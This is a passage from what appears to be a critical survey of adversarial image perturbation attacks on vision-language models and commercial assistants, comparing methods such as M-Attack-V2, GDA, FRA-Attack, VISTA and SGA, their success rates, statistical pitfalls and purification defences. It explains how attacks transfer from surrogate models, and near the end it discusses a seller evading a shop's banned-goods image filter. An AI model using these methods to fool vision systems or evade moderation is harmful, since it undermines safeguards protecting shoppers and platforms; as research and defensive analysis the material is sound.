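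| Assistant | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 8/255 | M-Attack-V2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% | 49% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% | 98% | 57% |
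| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% | 69% | 20% |

The abstract uses the 100-pair results, but the 1,000-pair results are a better guide because, with only 100 pairs, chance alone can move a rate near 60% by about ten points either way. Other tables in the same paper, apparently with the same settings, give 68% and 69% for GPT-6 Astra, and 58% and 72% for GPT-6 Luna. M-Attack-V2's lead over M-Attack is far too consistent to be noise, but chance could easily explain the ranking of the three OpenAI models.

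GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own descriptions as well as the other models'. Its success rate is almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's, so judging itself doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison much.

Newer assistants aren't always harder to attack. The GPT-6 models look more resistant than GPT-4o and GPT-5, since M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 99% of cases on GPT-4o and 100% on GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting. But for Claude, the success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Sonnet 5.5. GPT-4o judged the older results, so small differences are meaningless, but the judge is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

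More reasoning doesn't help much either. On GPT-5, the attack's success rate stayed between 96% and 100% at all three reasoning settings. The reasoning model o3 sometimes detected something odd in an image and zoomed in on it, but still described the target. The attack succeeded in 98% of cases, probably because the reasoning starts from image features that the attack has already changed.

An attack's success depends on its surrogate models as well as its search method. Adding two surrogates from outside the CLIP family raised M-Attack-V2's success rates on the three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points. With the same five surrogates as MPCAttack, another 2026 method, M-Attack-V2 had a 74% success rate on GPT-6 Astra, compared with 48% for MPCAttack.

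People can sometimes see these perturbations. Zhao and colleagues asked participants to sort altered images from clean ones. At 16/255, participants flagged 42% of the altered images and 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they flagged 27% and 7%. Someone who wasn't looking for changes would presumably notice fewer.

### What three other attacks optimise

FRA-Attack, by Yuan and colleagues, is also designed to make the assistant give a description the attacker has chosen. So is VISTA, which *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* introduced in October 2026. Zhang and colleagues' Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA) succeeds if the assistant gives any wrong description.

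| Attack | What guides the search | Use of the victim's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GDA | The parts of the image that its caption describes | None |
| FRA-Attack | Fine variation in the target's features, with a smoothed gradient | None |
| VISTA | The regions whose removal changes a model's answers | In one of two versions |

**GDA** is based on the finding that different models rely on different parts of an image. Zhang and colleagues compared the patches most important to CLIP's image encoder with those most important to LLaVA, an open assistant built on that encoder. The top 20% of patches overlapped by 0.11 (shared patches divided by all patches in either set), about what two random selections would give. The patches that best match a caption overlapped with LLaVA's by 0.22, which is still low but twice the chance level.

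GDA captions the image, finds the regions that match the caption and concentrates its changes there. Its loss pushes the altered image away from the caption and the clean image, and pushes the patches for each noun phrase away from their original features.

GDA limits the average change per pixel to 8/255, not the maximum, so its budget isn't comparable with those of the other attacks. It spreads a fifth of this budget evenly across all pixels and distributes the rest in proportion to each pixel's relevance in the caption map. A pixel with three times the average relevance may therefore change by 1.6 + 3 × 6.4 = 20.8 steps out of 255, which is more than M-Attack-V2 allows for any pixel.

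This flexibility accounts for much of GDA's advantage. On Qwen2.5-VL, an open assistant, GDA succeeded in 39.0% of cases and VT-Attack, the strongest older method on that model, in 31.4%. When every pixel had the same limit, GDA's rate fell to 31.2%, and its lead on LLaVA shrank from 9.4 points to 2.8. Standard measures of image quality rated GDA's images about as close to the originals as VT-Attack's, so concentrating the change may be a reasonable choice. But GDA's higher success rate isn't evidence that the new loss is much stronger.

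With a single CLIP surrogate, GDA succeeded in 16.6% of captioning cases on GPT-4o. Using three CLIP encoders and randomly varied inputs raised this to 80.0%, and this version also succeeded in 66.8% of cases on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. With the same additions, VT-Attack scored 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7% on the three models, respectively. On GPT-4o, the additions therefore contributed far more to GDA's success rate (63.4 percentage points) than its own design did (15.7 points over VT-Attack).

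Zhang and colleagues' success rates for visual question answering appear to include errors that the attack didn't cause. The table lists a success rate of 19.4% for GPT-4o on unaltered images, compared with 43.0% under GDA. They report that GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61 of 100 chest X-rays altered by GDA, but they give no error rate for the originals.

In **FRA-Attack**, Yuan and colleagues argue that comparing crops mostly repeats the whole-image comparison, because neighbouring patches have similar features. FRA-Attack keeps the whole-image comparison and uses the discrete cosine transform, a standard tool in image compression, to separate slow from fast variation in the patch features. It then also compares the two images' strongest fast-varying components, which should carry the details that distinguish the main subject.

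For the pixel gradient, it does the opposite and suppresses fast variation, which Yuan and colleagues attribute mostly to quirks of the surrogate. If d is a component's frequency on a scale from 0 to 1, the filter multiplies it by

(1 − d)^1.5

A component halfway up the scale keeps 35% of its strength, and one at 0.9 keeps 3%. The two steps don't conflict, because one concerns differences between patches and the other concerns differences between pixels. The filter may help for the same reason resizing helped SGA.

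Yuan and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs at 16/255 with the stricter 0.5 threshold.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4% | 49.2% | 26.8% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% |
| FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| FRA-Attack without the gradient filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| FRA-Attack without the feature comparison | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% |

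The comparison omits M-Attack-V2's secondary target images, so FRA-Attack's lead may be somewhat too large. The table still independently confirms that M-Attack-V2 improves on M-Attack. On Gemini, FRA-Attack did slightly better without the gradient filter, although the text says the filter gives a marginal gain there.

The number of surrogate models again mattered more than the choice of method. With one CLIP encoder as the surrogate instead of three, FRA-Attack's score fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini, and M-Attack scored 1% or 2% on each.

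**VISTA** finds out where to change the image by asking. The attacker hides one region of the photograph at a time and sends the result to a probing model with three kinds of prompt: a neutral request for a description, a question about whether the target concept is present, and a prompt that presupposes the target. Each region then gets a score

u = w₁D + w₂C + w₃I + w₄S

D is the change in the neutral description, C is how readily the model recognises the target concept, I is how readily it follows the misleading prompt, and S is the shift in meaning from the original towards the target. D has the largest weight, followed by C, I and S. VISTA gives high-scoring regions stronger gradient updates and up to the full pixel budget, and gives other regions less, so unlike GDA it never exceeds the stated maximum. All gradients come from surrogate models, which include CLIP and parts of open assistants.

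VISTA-Proxy uses an open assistant as the probing model, so the attacker never queries the victim. VISTA-Victim uses the victim as the probing model. The paper reports success rates of up to 93% for VISTA-Proxy and up to 97% for VISTA-Victim across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both figures are maxima, so the four-point difference doesn't measure how much querying the victim helps. If the typical gap is close to four points, though, an attacker gains little by probing the victim directly.

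Unlike AttackVLM and VLAttack, VISTA-Victim uses its queries only to choose regions. Its perturbations appear smaller than M-Attack-V2's. The paper gives a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) change of at most 8/255 per pixel value, compared with about 11/255 for M-Attack-V2 at its standard budget.

### Cleaning the image first

An assistant's operator can process every uploaded image before it reaches the model. Zhao and colleagues tested JPEG compression and DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove both the noise and the perturbation. The table gives M-Attack-V2's success rates at 16/255.

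| Processing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| DiffPure, light | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| DiffPure, strong | 7% | 6% | 8% |

JPEG compression does little against this attack, though it has a modest effect on Gemini. Strong purification almost stops the attack, but Zhao and colleagues describe that setting as close to regenerating the image. They don't measure how much it harms descriptions of clean photographs, which an operator would need to know because nearly all uploads are clean. The tests also cover only older assistants.

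JPEG compression worked better against GDA, cutting its average success rate across eight assistants, six of them open, from 43.3% to 29.4%. DiffPure cut it to 25.8%, while reducing the number of colour levels only cut it to 42.0%. GDA's perturbations are probably easier to remove because it uses a smaller average budget and a single surrogate.

That test shows little about how well defences protect the two commercial assistants, because Zhang and colleagues used the single-surrogate version of the attack, which succeeded in only 16.6% of cases on GPT-4o and 12.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash before any defence. JPEG compression lowered those rates to 8.4% and 8.8%. They did not test any defence against the version that reached 80.0% on GPT-4o.

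## What the methods share and what their success rates measure

Nearly all these attacks, whether on CLIP or GPT-6 Astra, use another model's gradients to move the image's embedding. The table shows how the main methods differ. "Surrogate" here means a public model with no known relation to the victim, as opposed to the victim's parent.

| Attack | Access | What the search optimises | Changes | Data needed | Budget | Victims tested |
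|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | Surrogate | Lower similarity to all the image's captions, at five sizes | Image, text | About five captions per image | 2/255, one word | ALBEF, TCL, CLIP, BLIP |
| DRA | Surrogate | The same, with gradients from blended images | Image, text | As SGA | 2/255 or 8/255, one word | As SGA, plus three assistants |
| MAA | Surrogate | Lower similarity of crops to the clean image and caption | Image, text | A caption | 4/255, one word | As SGA, plus CLIP-Large and two open assistants |
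| HQA-VLAttack | Surrogate | Matched pairs apart, unmatched pairs together | Image, text | The image's captions and other images' captions | 2/255, one word | As SGA, plus examples on two assistants |
| SimVLA | Surrogate | Lower similarity to trimmed captions, on noisy copies | Image, text | The image's captions | 2/255, one word | ALBEF, TCL, CLIP, two hardened CLIPs |
| DeBias-Attack | Surrogate | Lower similarity, with the surrogate's bias removed | Image, text | Captions and an average image | 8/255, one word | ALBEF, TCL, CLIP |
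| VLAttack | Parent, plus hard-label answers | Features unlike the clean image's in every block | Image, text | The text that accompanies the image | 16/255, one word | Fine-tuned ViLT, BLIP, UniTAB, OFA, CLIP |
| VQAttack | Parent or surrogate | The same, then failure to fill in the answer | Image, text | The question and correct answers | 16/255, several words | Fine-tuned ViLT, ALBEF, TCL, VLMo |
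| ETU | Surrogate | One pattern that separates many images from their captions | Image | A set of image-caption pairs | 12/255 | ALBEF, TCL, CLIP, BLIP |
| C-PGC, HRA | Surrogate | One pattern and one word that do the same | Image, text | A set of image-caption pairs | 12/255, one word | ALBEF, TCL, CLIP, BLIP |
| AttackVLM | Surrogate, plus answers | Higher similarity to a target | Image | A target image | 16/255 in later tests | Assistants |
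| M-Attack, M-Attack-V2, FRA-Attack | Several surrogates | Higher similarity to a target's details | Image | A target image | 16/255 | GPT, Claude, Gemini |
| GDA | One or several surrogates | Lower similarity in the regions a caption describes | Image | A generated caption | 8/255 on average | Open assistants, GPT, Gemini |
| VISTA | Surrogates, plus answers in one version | Higher similarity to a target in influential regions | Image | A target image | Fixed maximum per pixel | GPT, Gemini, Claude |

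### How many methods there are

Liu and colleagues' phrase "only a handful of methods" matches their reference list. They cite four transfer attacks on VLP models (SGA, DRA, VQAttack and ETU) and five query attacks. Of the five query attacks, only VLAttack targets a vision-language model. Three attack language models, and one puts an adversarial patch on an image.

The claim undercounted transfer attacks even then. At least eight had appeared by the end of 2024: SGA, VLP-attack, SA-Attack, DRA, CMI-Attack, ETU, C-PGC and DO-UAP. MAA, SA-AET, GLEAM and HQA-VLAttack itself followed in 2025, and 2S-GDA, SimVLA, DeBias-Attack and HRA in 2026, which makes 16. Attacks on assistants add nine: AttackVLM, Chain of Attack, VT-Attack, M-Attack and its revision, MPCAttack, FRA-Attack, GDA and VISTA.

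VLAttack and VQAttack are the only clear examples of attacks from a public parent model. QAVA is similar but needs only a shared alignment module.

None of these methods relies on queries alone. VLAttack, AttackVLM and one version of VISTA use the victim model's answers, but all three also use gradients from another model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, describe VLAttack as a transfer attack. By that classification, Liu and colleagues' query category would contain no vision-language methods.

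The description "in its infancy" is easier to defend when the field is compared with image classification. Wang and colleagues collected more than a hundred transfer attacks on image classifiers, but cite only 15 works on attacks that carry over between vision-language models. Dai and colleagues searched Google Scholar for attacks on vision-language models and found about 2,670 papers from 2024. That search also covers jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce harmful content) and other attacks that don't involve small perturbations, so the total is a poor guide to how many methods of this kind exist.

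### How much of the success comes from the text

In Lu and colleagues' image-to-text tests from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, PGD scores 8.96%, BERT-Attack 29.33% and SGA 33.38%. On TCL, they score 3.06%, 12.64% and 45.42%. SGA scores about 4 points higher than BERT-Attack on CLIP-ViT and 33 points higher on TCL, but these differences don't necessarily measure the effect of SGA's image change.

That subtraction would be wrong for three reasons. First, SGA's image and word changes aren't the ones that PGD and BERT-Attack produce. Second, in some cases either change alone would make the model fail, and subtracting counts all of those as the word's effect. Third, an attack succeeds only when it crosses a threshold. In the earlier bicycle example, the correct caption lost first place only because both changes lowered its score, so the success can't be assigned to one of them.

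In the supplement to their paper, Lu and colleagues test SGA with only one input changed, which avoids the first problem. The last column of the table gives the rate expected if the two changes worked independently, with a case failing whenever either change alone would make it fail.

| Surrogate → victim | SGA, image only | SGA, word only | SGA, both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
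| ALBEF → TCL | 21.18% | 12.64% | 45.42% | 31.1% |
| TCL → ALBEF | 27.11% | 10.84% | 48.91% | 35.0% |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 10.92% | 27.24% | 33.38% | 35.2% |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 11.24% | 29.89% | 38.76% | 37.8% |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 3.86% | 8.13% | 13.40% | 11.7% |

From ALBEF to TCL, the success rates for changing only the image and only the words add up to 33.82%, so at least 11.6% of cases needed both changes. The CLIP models show no sign of this, and changing only the words achieves about four-fifths of SGA's success. The same holds on MSCOCO, where BERT-Attack alone scores 44.94% from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT and SGA scores 57.06%.

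In text-to-image retrieval, where the altered caption is the query rather than part of the gallery, changing the word also succeeds more often than changing the image on CLIP-ViT (36.82% versus 16.72%, with ALBEF as the surrogate). On TCL, the two success rates are about equal (26.43% and 28.00%).

The choice of surrogate hardly affects the word changes. These are SGA's single-input results with CLIP-ViT as the victim:

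| Model used to compute the attack | Word only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT itself | 31.78% | 94.11% |
| ALBEF | 27.24% | 10.92% |
| TCL | 27.98% | 10.92% |
| CLIP-CNN | 26.50% | 3.19% |

For an attacker with full access to the victim model, using that model to choose the word change raises the success rate by only about four or five points, but using it to compute the image change raises the rate by more than 80. This supports the earlier explanation that a pixel change exploits the quirks of one network, while a word change alters the caption's meaning.

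### Whether the altered caption is still true

To find out how many of these successes come from false captions, researchers would have to show people the clean photograph with the altered caption and ask whether the caption still fits. Liu and colleagues state in their conference checklist that their work involved no human participants, so their claim to preserve meaning rests only on word vectors. VLAttack's raters judged the victim model's answers, and participants in the M-Attack-V2 study looked for altered pixels, so neither study tested whether altered captions still fit the photographs.

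Even without ratings, SGA's single-input results give a rough range for its success rates. The upper end is the published rates, which would hold if people accepted every altered caption. At the lower end, people would reject every altered caption and only the image change would count. The rate for attacks built on ALBEF would then fall from 33.38% to about 11% on CLIP-ViT and from 45.42% to about 21% on TCL. About two-thirds of the CLIP-ViT rate therefore depends on whether people would accept the altered captions, which the paper doesn't test.

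The true value is probably well inside that range. Some replacements are harmless synonyms, but the search for the most damaging word tends to pick false ones.

The word's effect on CLIP may also have a less troubling explanation. CLIP-ViT ranks a correct caption first for a smaller share of clean photographs than ALBEF or TCL does, so its correct captions probably outscore incorrect ones by smaller margins. A harmless change of wording could then move an incorrect caption into first place.

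### Which cases the rates count

Lu and colleagues appear to leave out photographs that the victim matched wrongly before the attack. One unusually low rate already suggested this, and their other rates are stronger evidence. The Flickr30K test set has 1,000 images, so a share of all of them would be a multiple of 0.1%. PGD's rate on TCL is 3.06%, which is not a multiple of 0.1% but equals 29 out of 949. Every image-to-text rate for PGD and BERT-Attack at rank 1 fits one fixed total per victim: 959 for ALBEF, 949 for TCL, 815 for CLIP-ViT and 783 for CLIP-CNN. An arbitrary figure would fit such a total only about one time in ten, so it is very unlikely that all 32 rates fit by chance. The totals are almost certainly the numbers of photographs that each model matched correctly before the attack.

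HQA-VLAttack's rates fit the same four totals, so Liu and colleagues evidently left out the earlier mistakes too, even though their definition suggests otherwise. The two papers' rates are therefore comparable.

Comparing victims is harder, because each rate refers to a different set of photographs. SGA's rates from ALBEF, 45.42% on TCL and 33.38% on CLIP-ViT, make CLIP-ViT look much more resistant. These rates correspond to about 431 new errors on TCL and 272 on CLIP-ViT. On the clean images, TCL made 51 errors and CLIP-ViT made 185. If all the clean-image errors remain, the two models end with similar totals, 482 wrong answers out of 1,000 for TCL and 457 for CLIP-ViT.

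An attack can also succeed at rank 1 by moving the correct captions only a few places down the results. SGA's success rate in transfer from ALBEF to TCL is 45.42% at rank 1 but 16.48% at rank 10, and on CLIP-ViT it falls from 33.38% to 9.04%. Most successful attacks thus leave a correct caption among the first ten results. BERT-Attack's word changes almost never push all the correct captions out of the first ten on TCL, where its rate drops from 12.64% to 0.90%.

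Clean errors are also a problem in image classification, and sometimes a worse one. Wang and colleagues' formula for success rate divides by all the adversarial examples. The single-step fast gradient sign method scores 40.0% on a classifier trained to resist attacks and 11.9% on an ordinary vision transformer. Its repeated version scores 39.7% and 7.5% on the same two models. A defended model is unlikely to be that much easier to fool, so most of the 40% is probably images it would have misclassified without the attack.

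### Four models and two collections of photographs

Most of the retrieval results come from the same four victim models, which have much in common. ALBEF and TCL share an architecture, and the two CLIP models share their training data. ALBEF, TCL and CLIP-ViT all use a vision transformer of the same size, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The image-to-text success rates on Flickr30K are easier to interpret when averaged by how the surrogate and victim are related than when read pair by pair.

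| Surrogate and victim | BERT-Attack, word only | SGA | DRA | HQA-VLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type (4 pairs) | 20.5% | 41.1% | 45.4% | 68.2% |
| Fused to aligned (4 pairs) | 31.3% | 35.0% | 40.9% | 54.9% |
| Aligned to fused (4 pairs) | 10.6% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 23.2% |

SGA beats a one-word change by about 21 points when the surrogate and victim models are of the same type, but by only three or four when they aren't. HQA-VLAttack's lead over the word change is also much larger when the types match, although it stays above 12 points in every group. Papers tend to emphasise the top row, but it is the least relevant to a real attacker who knows nothing about the victim, because they can't count on having a surrogate of the same type.

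The data are just as narrow. Flickr30K and MSCOCO are similar collections of captioned photographs, and RefCOCO+, the usual third dataset, takes its photographs from MSCOCO. The two retrieval tests differ mainly in size. Flickr30K has 5,000 test captions and MSCOCO about 25,000, so MSCOCO has more captions that closely resemble the correct one. This is probably much of the reason nearly every attack scores higher on MSCOCO. A success rate depends on the size of the gallery as well as on the attack, so results could be quite different on a search engine with millions of items.

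### How large a difference has to be

Lu and colleagues report that SGA's image-to-text transfer rates at rank 1 vary by 0.07 to 0.99 points over repeated runs. Liu and colleagues give no error bars, saying that their results are stable and that earlier studies rarely report error bars.

Repeated runs measure only the randomness of the attack, not how much the rate would change with a different set of photographs. For a rate p measured on n photographs, the standard error from the choice of photographs is √(p(1 − p)/n). SGA's 45.42% on 949 photographs has a standard error of 1.6 points, nearly three times the 0.60-point spread between runs.

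Two attacks tested on the same photographs allow a more precise comparison. Let b be the number of photographs on which only the first attack succeeds, and c the number on which only the second does. The difference between their rates is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of at most

√(b + c)/n.

The papers report success rates but not how many photographs each method succeeds on where the other fails, so a reader can only work out limits on the standard error of the difference between two methods. When attacks are transferred from ALBEF to TCL, HQA-VLAttack succeeds on 693 photographs and DRA on 472. Even if the two sets of successes overlapped as little as possible, the standard error would be below three percentage points. The difference is 23 points, which is too large for sampling error to explain.

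DRA's lead over SGA on the same pair is 4.3 points, or about 41 photographs. That is a clear improvement if the two attacks mostly succeed on the same photographs, but it could be chance if they mostly succeed on different ones. SimVLA's lead over HQA-VLAttack from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT (52.52% against 52.15%) is three photographs.

These calculations also don't account for repeated use of the same test set. Researchers have compared successive methods on the same 1,000 photographs and four victim models, and some tuned their settings on them. The published rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than the same attacks would achieve on new photographs and models.

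### What a fair comparison requires

Wang and colleagues tested the image classification attacks on the same 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255 and usually the same surrogate. They ran each attack against eight ordinary classifiers and five defences, and found that some published methods failed to beat older baselines. Averaging the outputs of several surrogates, the simplest way to combine them, scored 66.8% across all 13 targets. Only two of the seven newer ensemble methods scored higher, although at least one of the other five builds its ensemble from a single network.

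Their advice on comparisons applies to vision-language attacks as well:

- **Compare like with like.** Momentum, image transformations and new loss functions can work together, so a test of one complete method against another doesn't show which part helps. HQA-VLAttack's loss and MAA's crops could probably go into the same attack. Chen and colleagues' experiments with block shuffling, which helped SGA and SA-AET but not DRA, are closer to what is needed.
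- **Use current victims.** Wang and colleagues recommend the updated versions of standard classifiers, because newer training has made them more robust. The four usual retrieval models date from 2021 and 2022.
- **Report the cost.** An attack that computes more gradients should do better, but some papers, such as MAA's, give no running times.
- **Save the image before testing it.** Saving rounds the fractional colour values that an attack computes.

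Rounding pixel values when saving an altered image matters more for retrieval than for image classification. SGA changes each pixel value in steps of 0.5/255, up to a limit of 2/255, so rounding can change a single pixel's perturbation by a quarter of that limit. With a limit of 16/255, the same rounding is about 3% of the limit. In their experimental settings, Lu and colleagues describe how they resized altered images to fit each victim model, but they don't mention saving them as image files first.

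## Practical settings that remain untested

A seller might upload an altered photograph to an online shop whose search engine matches pictures to words. The shop might compare the photograph with its own list of descriptions, for example to catch banned goods, in which case a seller of flick knives would want it to stop matching "a folding knife". The shop might also add the photograph to the gallery that shoppers search, where a seller of cheap rucksacks would want it to appear when someone types "leather briefcase".

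The published retrieval attacks stop a search with a picture from returning its correct descriptions, and a search with those descriptions from returning the picture. This would help the knife seller, but the rucksack seller's listing would disappear from searches where it belongs.

### What the seller controls

| | The seller has | The main retrieval attacks assume |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | One | Every photograph in the test set |
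| Text | At most the title of one listing | One changed word in every caption |
| The gallery's wording | A guess | The exact captions |
| The victim model | Unknown, perhaps private | Unknown, but tested on a few public models |
| Feedback | Search results, as often as the shop allows | None |
| Processing after upload | Cropping, resizing and compression | Usually only resizing |
| Goal | Avoid one description, or appear under another | Any wrong result in first place |

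The next table shows how far published work covers each of these differences. The last column gives the likely error from using the headline success rates to estimate the seller's chances.

| Setting | Grade | Closest evidence | Headline rates are probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photo compared with clean captions | Partly tested | PGD, SGA and ETU, images only | Too high |
| One altered photo in a clean gallery | Untested, none found | – | Wrong in either direction |
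| Control of the image only | Partly tested | The same, plus HRA's ablation | Too high |
| No matching captions | Partly tested | ETU on MSCOCO | Too high |
| No related surrogate | Tested, on older models | Transfer between CLIP and the fused models | Too high for pairs of similar models |
| Hard-label feedback with a query limit | Untested in retrieval, none found | VLAttack, on other tasks | Too low |
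| A chosen wrong result | Untested in retrieval, none found | Targeted attacks on assistants | Too high |
| Compression and resizing | Partly tested | SimVLA, with words still altered | Too high |
| Victims trained to resist attacks | Partly tested | SimVLA on TeCoA and FARE | Unclear |
| Newer encoders | Partly tested | SimVLA on assistants; none found for retrieval encoders | Unclear |
| Other languages | Untested, none found | – | Unclear |

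### A gallery the attacker hasn't touched

In Liu and colleagues' formal definition, the attacker has altered both the query and every item in the gallery, whether the victim searches captions or images.

Other papers do much the same, even where they don't define the gallery. BERT-Attack doesn't change the query image, so it can succeed in image-to-text retrieval only if the captions in the gallery have changed. It succeeds in the tests by Lu and colleagues and Ren and colleagues, and in those that Zhang and colleagues ran for MAA. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* describes a visual version of this set-up, in which the attacker adds a universal patch to every image in the test set.

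In image-to-text retrieval, an attack that changes only images is tested against clean captions, which is close to the knife seller's situation. When SGA changes only images, its success rate from ALBEF falls by more than half on TCL and by about two-thirds on CLIP-ViT. A shop's filter may also differ from these tests by flagging any photograph whose similarity to "a folding knife" exceeds a fixed threshold. The attacker would then only have to lower that one score, so Liu and colleagues' objection that SGA also lowers the scores of unmatched pairs wouldn't matter.

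There seems to be no published test of the rucksack seller's case, in which one altered photograph competes with thousands of clean ones. When researchers alter only the images in text-to-image retrieval, they alter the competing images too, which could bias the results either way. A small example shows this, using invented scores for the similarity of two photographs to the query "canvas rucksack".

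| Attack | Seller's photo | Rival's photo, also altered | Rival's photo, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | – | 0.27 |
| Lowers all similarities | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Lowers matched pairs, raises unmatched ones | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The attack that lowers all similarities fails in the altered gallery because the rival's score falls too, but in the clean gallery it pushes the seller's photo out of first place. The other attack succeeds in the altered gallery, where it has raised the rival's score, but fails in the clean one, where the rival's score is unchanged. Published text-to-image rates may therefore understate the effect of SGA's image changes on a single listing and overstate the effect of HQA-VLAttack's. Researchers could test this with existing attacks by altering one gallery image at a time.

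### Control of the photograph alone

Image-only attacks look even weaker when success means pushing every correct caption out of the top ten results. Ren and colleagues measured how often this happened on Flickr30K, using plain PGD with ALBEF as the surrogate model.

| Victim | Out of first place | Out of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| TCL | 3.69% | 0.60% |
| CLIP-ViT | 8.34% | 0.61% |
| CLIP-CNN | 9.96% | 1.96% |

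On MSCOCO, the figures for the first ten are 2.52%, 4.98% and 6.38%. PGD is the weakest image attack, so these rates are a lower bound. HQA-VLAttack and SimVLA are much stronger, but neither paper includes an image-only row in its main retrieval tables. HQA-VLAttack's captioning results suggest that its images would also do better than SGA's in retrieval, but they don't show by how much.

The usual pixel budget may also be too strict for this example. A limit of 2/255 keeps a change invisible even to someone who looks closely, but a shop accepts grainy photographs and has no reason to enforce it. Raising SimVLA's limit to 16/255 increases its success rate from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT from 52.52% to 72.15% at rank 1, and from 17.58% to 41.67% at rank 10. These rates come from changing a word as well as the image, so the seller couldn't expect to reach them with the photograph alone, but they show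 that a larger budget helps. The clean gallery, by contrast, lowers the seller's chances.

Some shops match titles as well as photographs, which gives the seller control of one text. Ren and colleagues ran a test that shows how little an adversarial word adds there. They supposed that a defender knew which word SGA had replaced and could either put a random string in its place or delete it. SGA's success rate on CLIP-ViT was 32.39% with the adversarial word and 30.31% with the random string. Deleting the word left it at 27.85%. (The paper's table labels both sets of results "substitution", but the second is evidently deletion.)

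Ren and colleagues say these defences precisely remove the adversarial word's adverse effect. The results suggest that most of that effect comes from losing the original word, which neither defence restores. A seller could probably achieve most of it by leaving "rucksack" out of the title, without a surrogate model or adversarial search.

### No captions to push away from

SGA uses the gallery's captions, which the seller doesn't have, so the seller would have to write or generate substitutes. Attacks on assistants have used generated captions, but there seems to be no retrieval test where the attacker uses generated captions and the victim searches human-written ones. This would be easy to test with existing code.

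With a universal perturbation, the attacker needs captions only while learning the pattern, on a dataset that Fang and colleagues treat as the attacker's own, and not for each new photograph. ETU, a universal perturbation that changes only the image, comes closest to the knife seller's situation. Its success on MSCOCO with a pattern learned from Flickr30K is the most worrying result for a shop, although it depends on a pixel budget of 12/255, and nearly every attack scores higher on MSCOCO.

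Among per-input attacks, the version of HQA-VLAttack without its contrastive stage comes closest, because its image search uses no text. That version still changed a word in each caption.

### A surrogate unrelated to the shop's model

Most of the retrieval papers transfer attacks between fused and aligned models, which makes this the best-tested of the settings. Attack success rates fall sharply in these transfers. Ren and colleagues' tests on BLIP show how much the choice of surrogate matters.

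| Surrogate | SGA, rank 1 | SimVLA, rank 1 | SimVLA, rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 36.07% | 57.18% | 27.34% |
| CLIP-CNN | 13.62% | 25.52% | 6.00% |

Junnan Li was the lead author of both ALBEF and BLIP, so the first row may reflect an unusually lucky choice of surrogate. The second row better shows what an attacker who knows nothing about the victim model can expect.

An overlooked difference in input size may exaggerate the drop in attack success between model types. Lu and colleagues shrink images computed on ALBEF or TCL to 224 by 224 pixels before testing them on CLIP, and enlarge images computed on CLIP to 384 by 384 for ALBEF or TCL. Images need no resizing between ALBEF and TCL or between the two CLIP models, so resizing happens only when the model type also changes. Some of the loss that papers attribute to architecture could come from resizing, which blurs the faint adversarial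 pattern. Running the same attack between two models of the same type, with an added resize, would separate the two effects.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025), which presents an attack called LSSA, suggests that an attacker can partly make up for using a surrogate unrelated to the target model by changing the pixels more. A larger pixel budget raised the black-box success rate in retrieval by over 15%, even when the surrogate and target had different architectures.

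A rough estimate of the success rate is possible for a knife seller who has an unrelated surrogate model, changes only the photograph and faces clean captions. On Flickr30K, SGA's images alone succeed in about 4% to 11% of cases when transferred between CLIP-ViT and the fused models. ETU, with six times the pixel budget, succeeds in about 10% to 19%. These rates count an attack as successful when the correct match is no longer ranked first, and they don't account for any compression by the shop.

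### Feedback and a query limit

The seller, like anyone else, can search the shop and see what comes up, but most of the retrieval attacks don't use this feedback. Wang and colleagues divide the black-box attacks on image classifiers that use such feedback into score-based attacks and decision-based attacks, which get only hard labels. Neither kind seems to have a published equivalent for vision-language retrieval. VLAttack uses hard-label answers on other tasks, but only to check images computed on the victim's parent model.

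A score-based attack can estimate a gradient it can't see. If s(v) is the victim's score for image v, u is a direction in which to change the pixels and h is a small step, the slope along u is approximately

[ s(v + hu) − s(v − hu) ] / 2h.

Estimating the slope for one colour value takes two queries. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so estimating the slope for all of them would take about 301,000 queries for a single PGD step. Practical attacks try random directions instead, which takes far fewer queries but gives a noisier gradient. With hard-label feedback, both queries in a pair often return the same answer, which provides no information about the slope.

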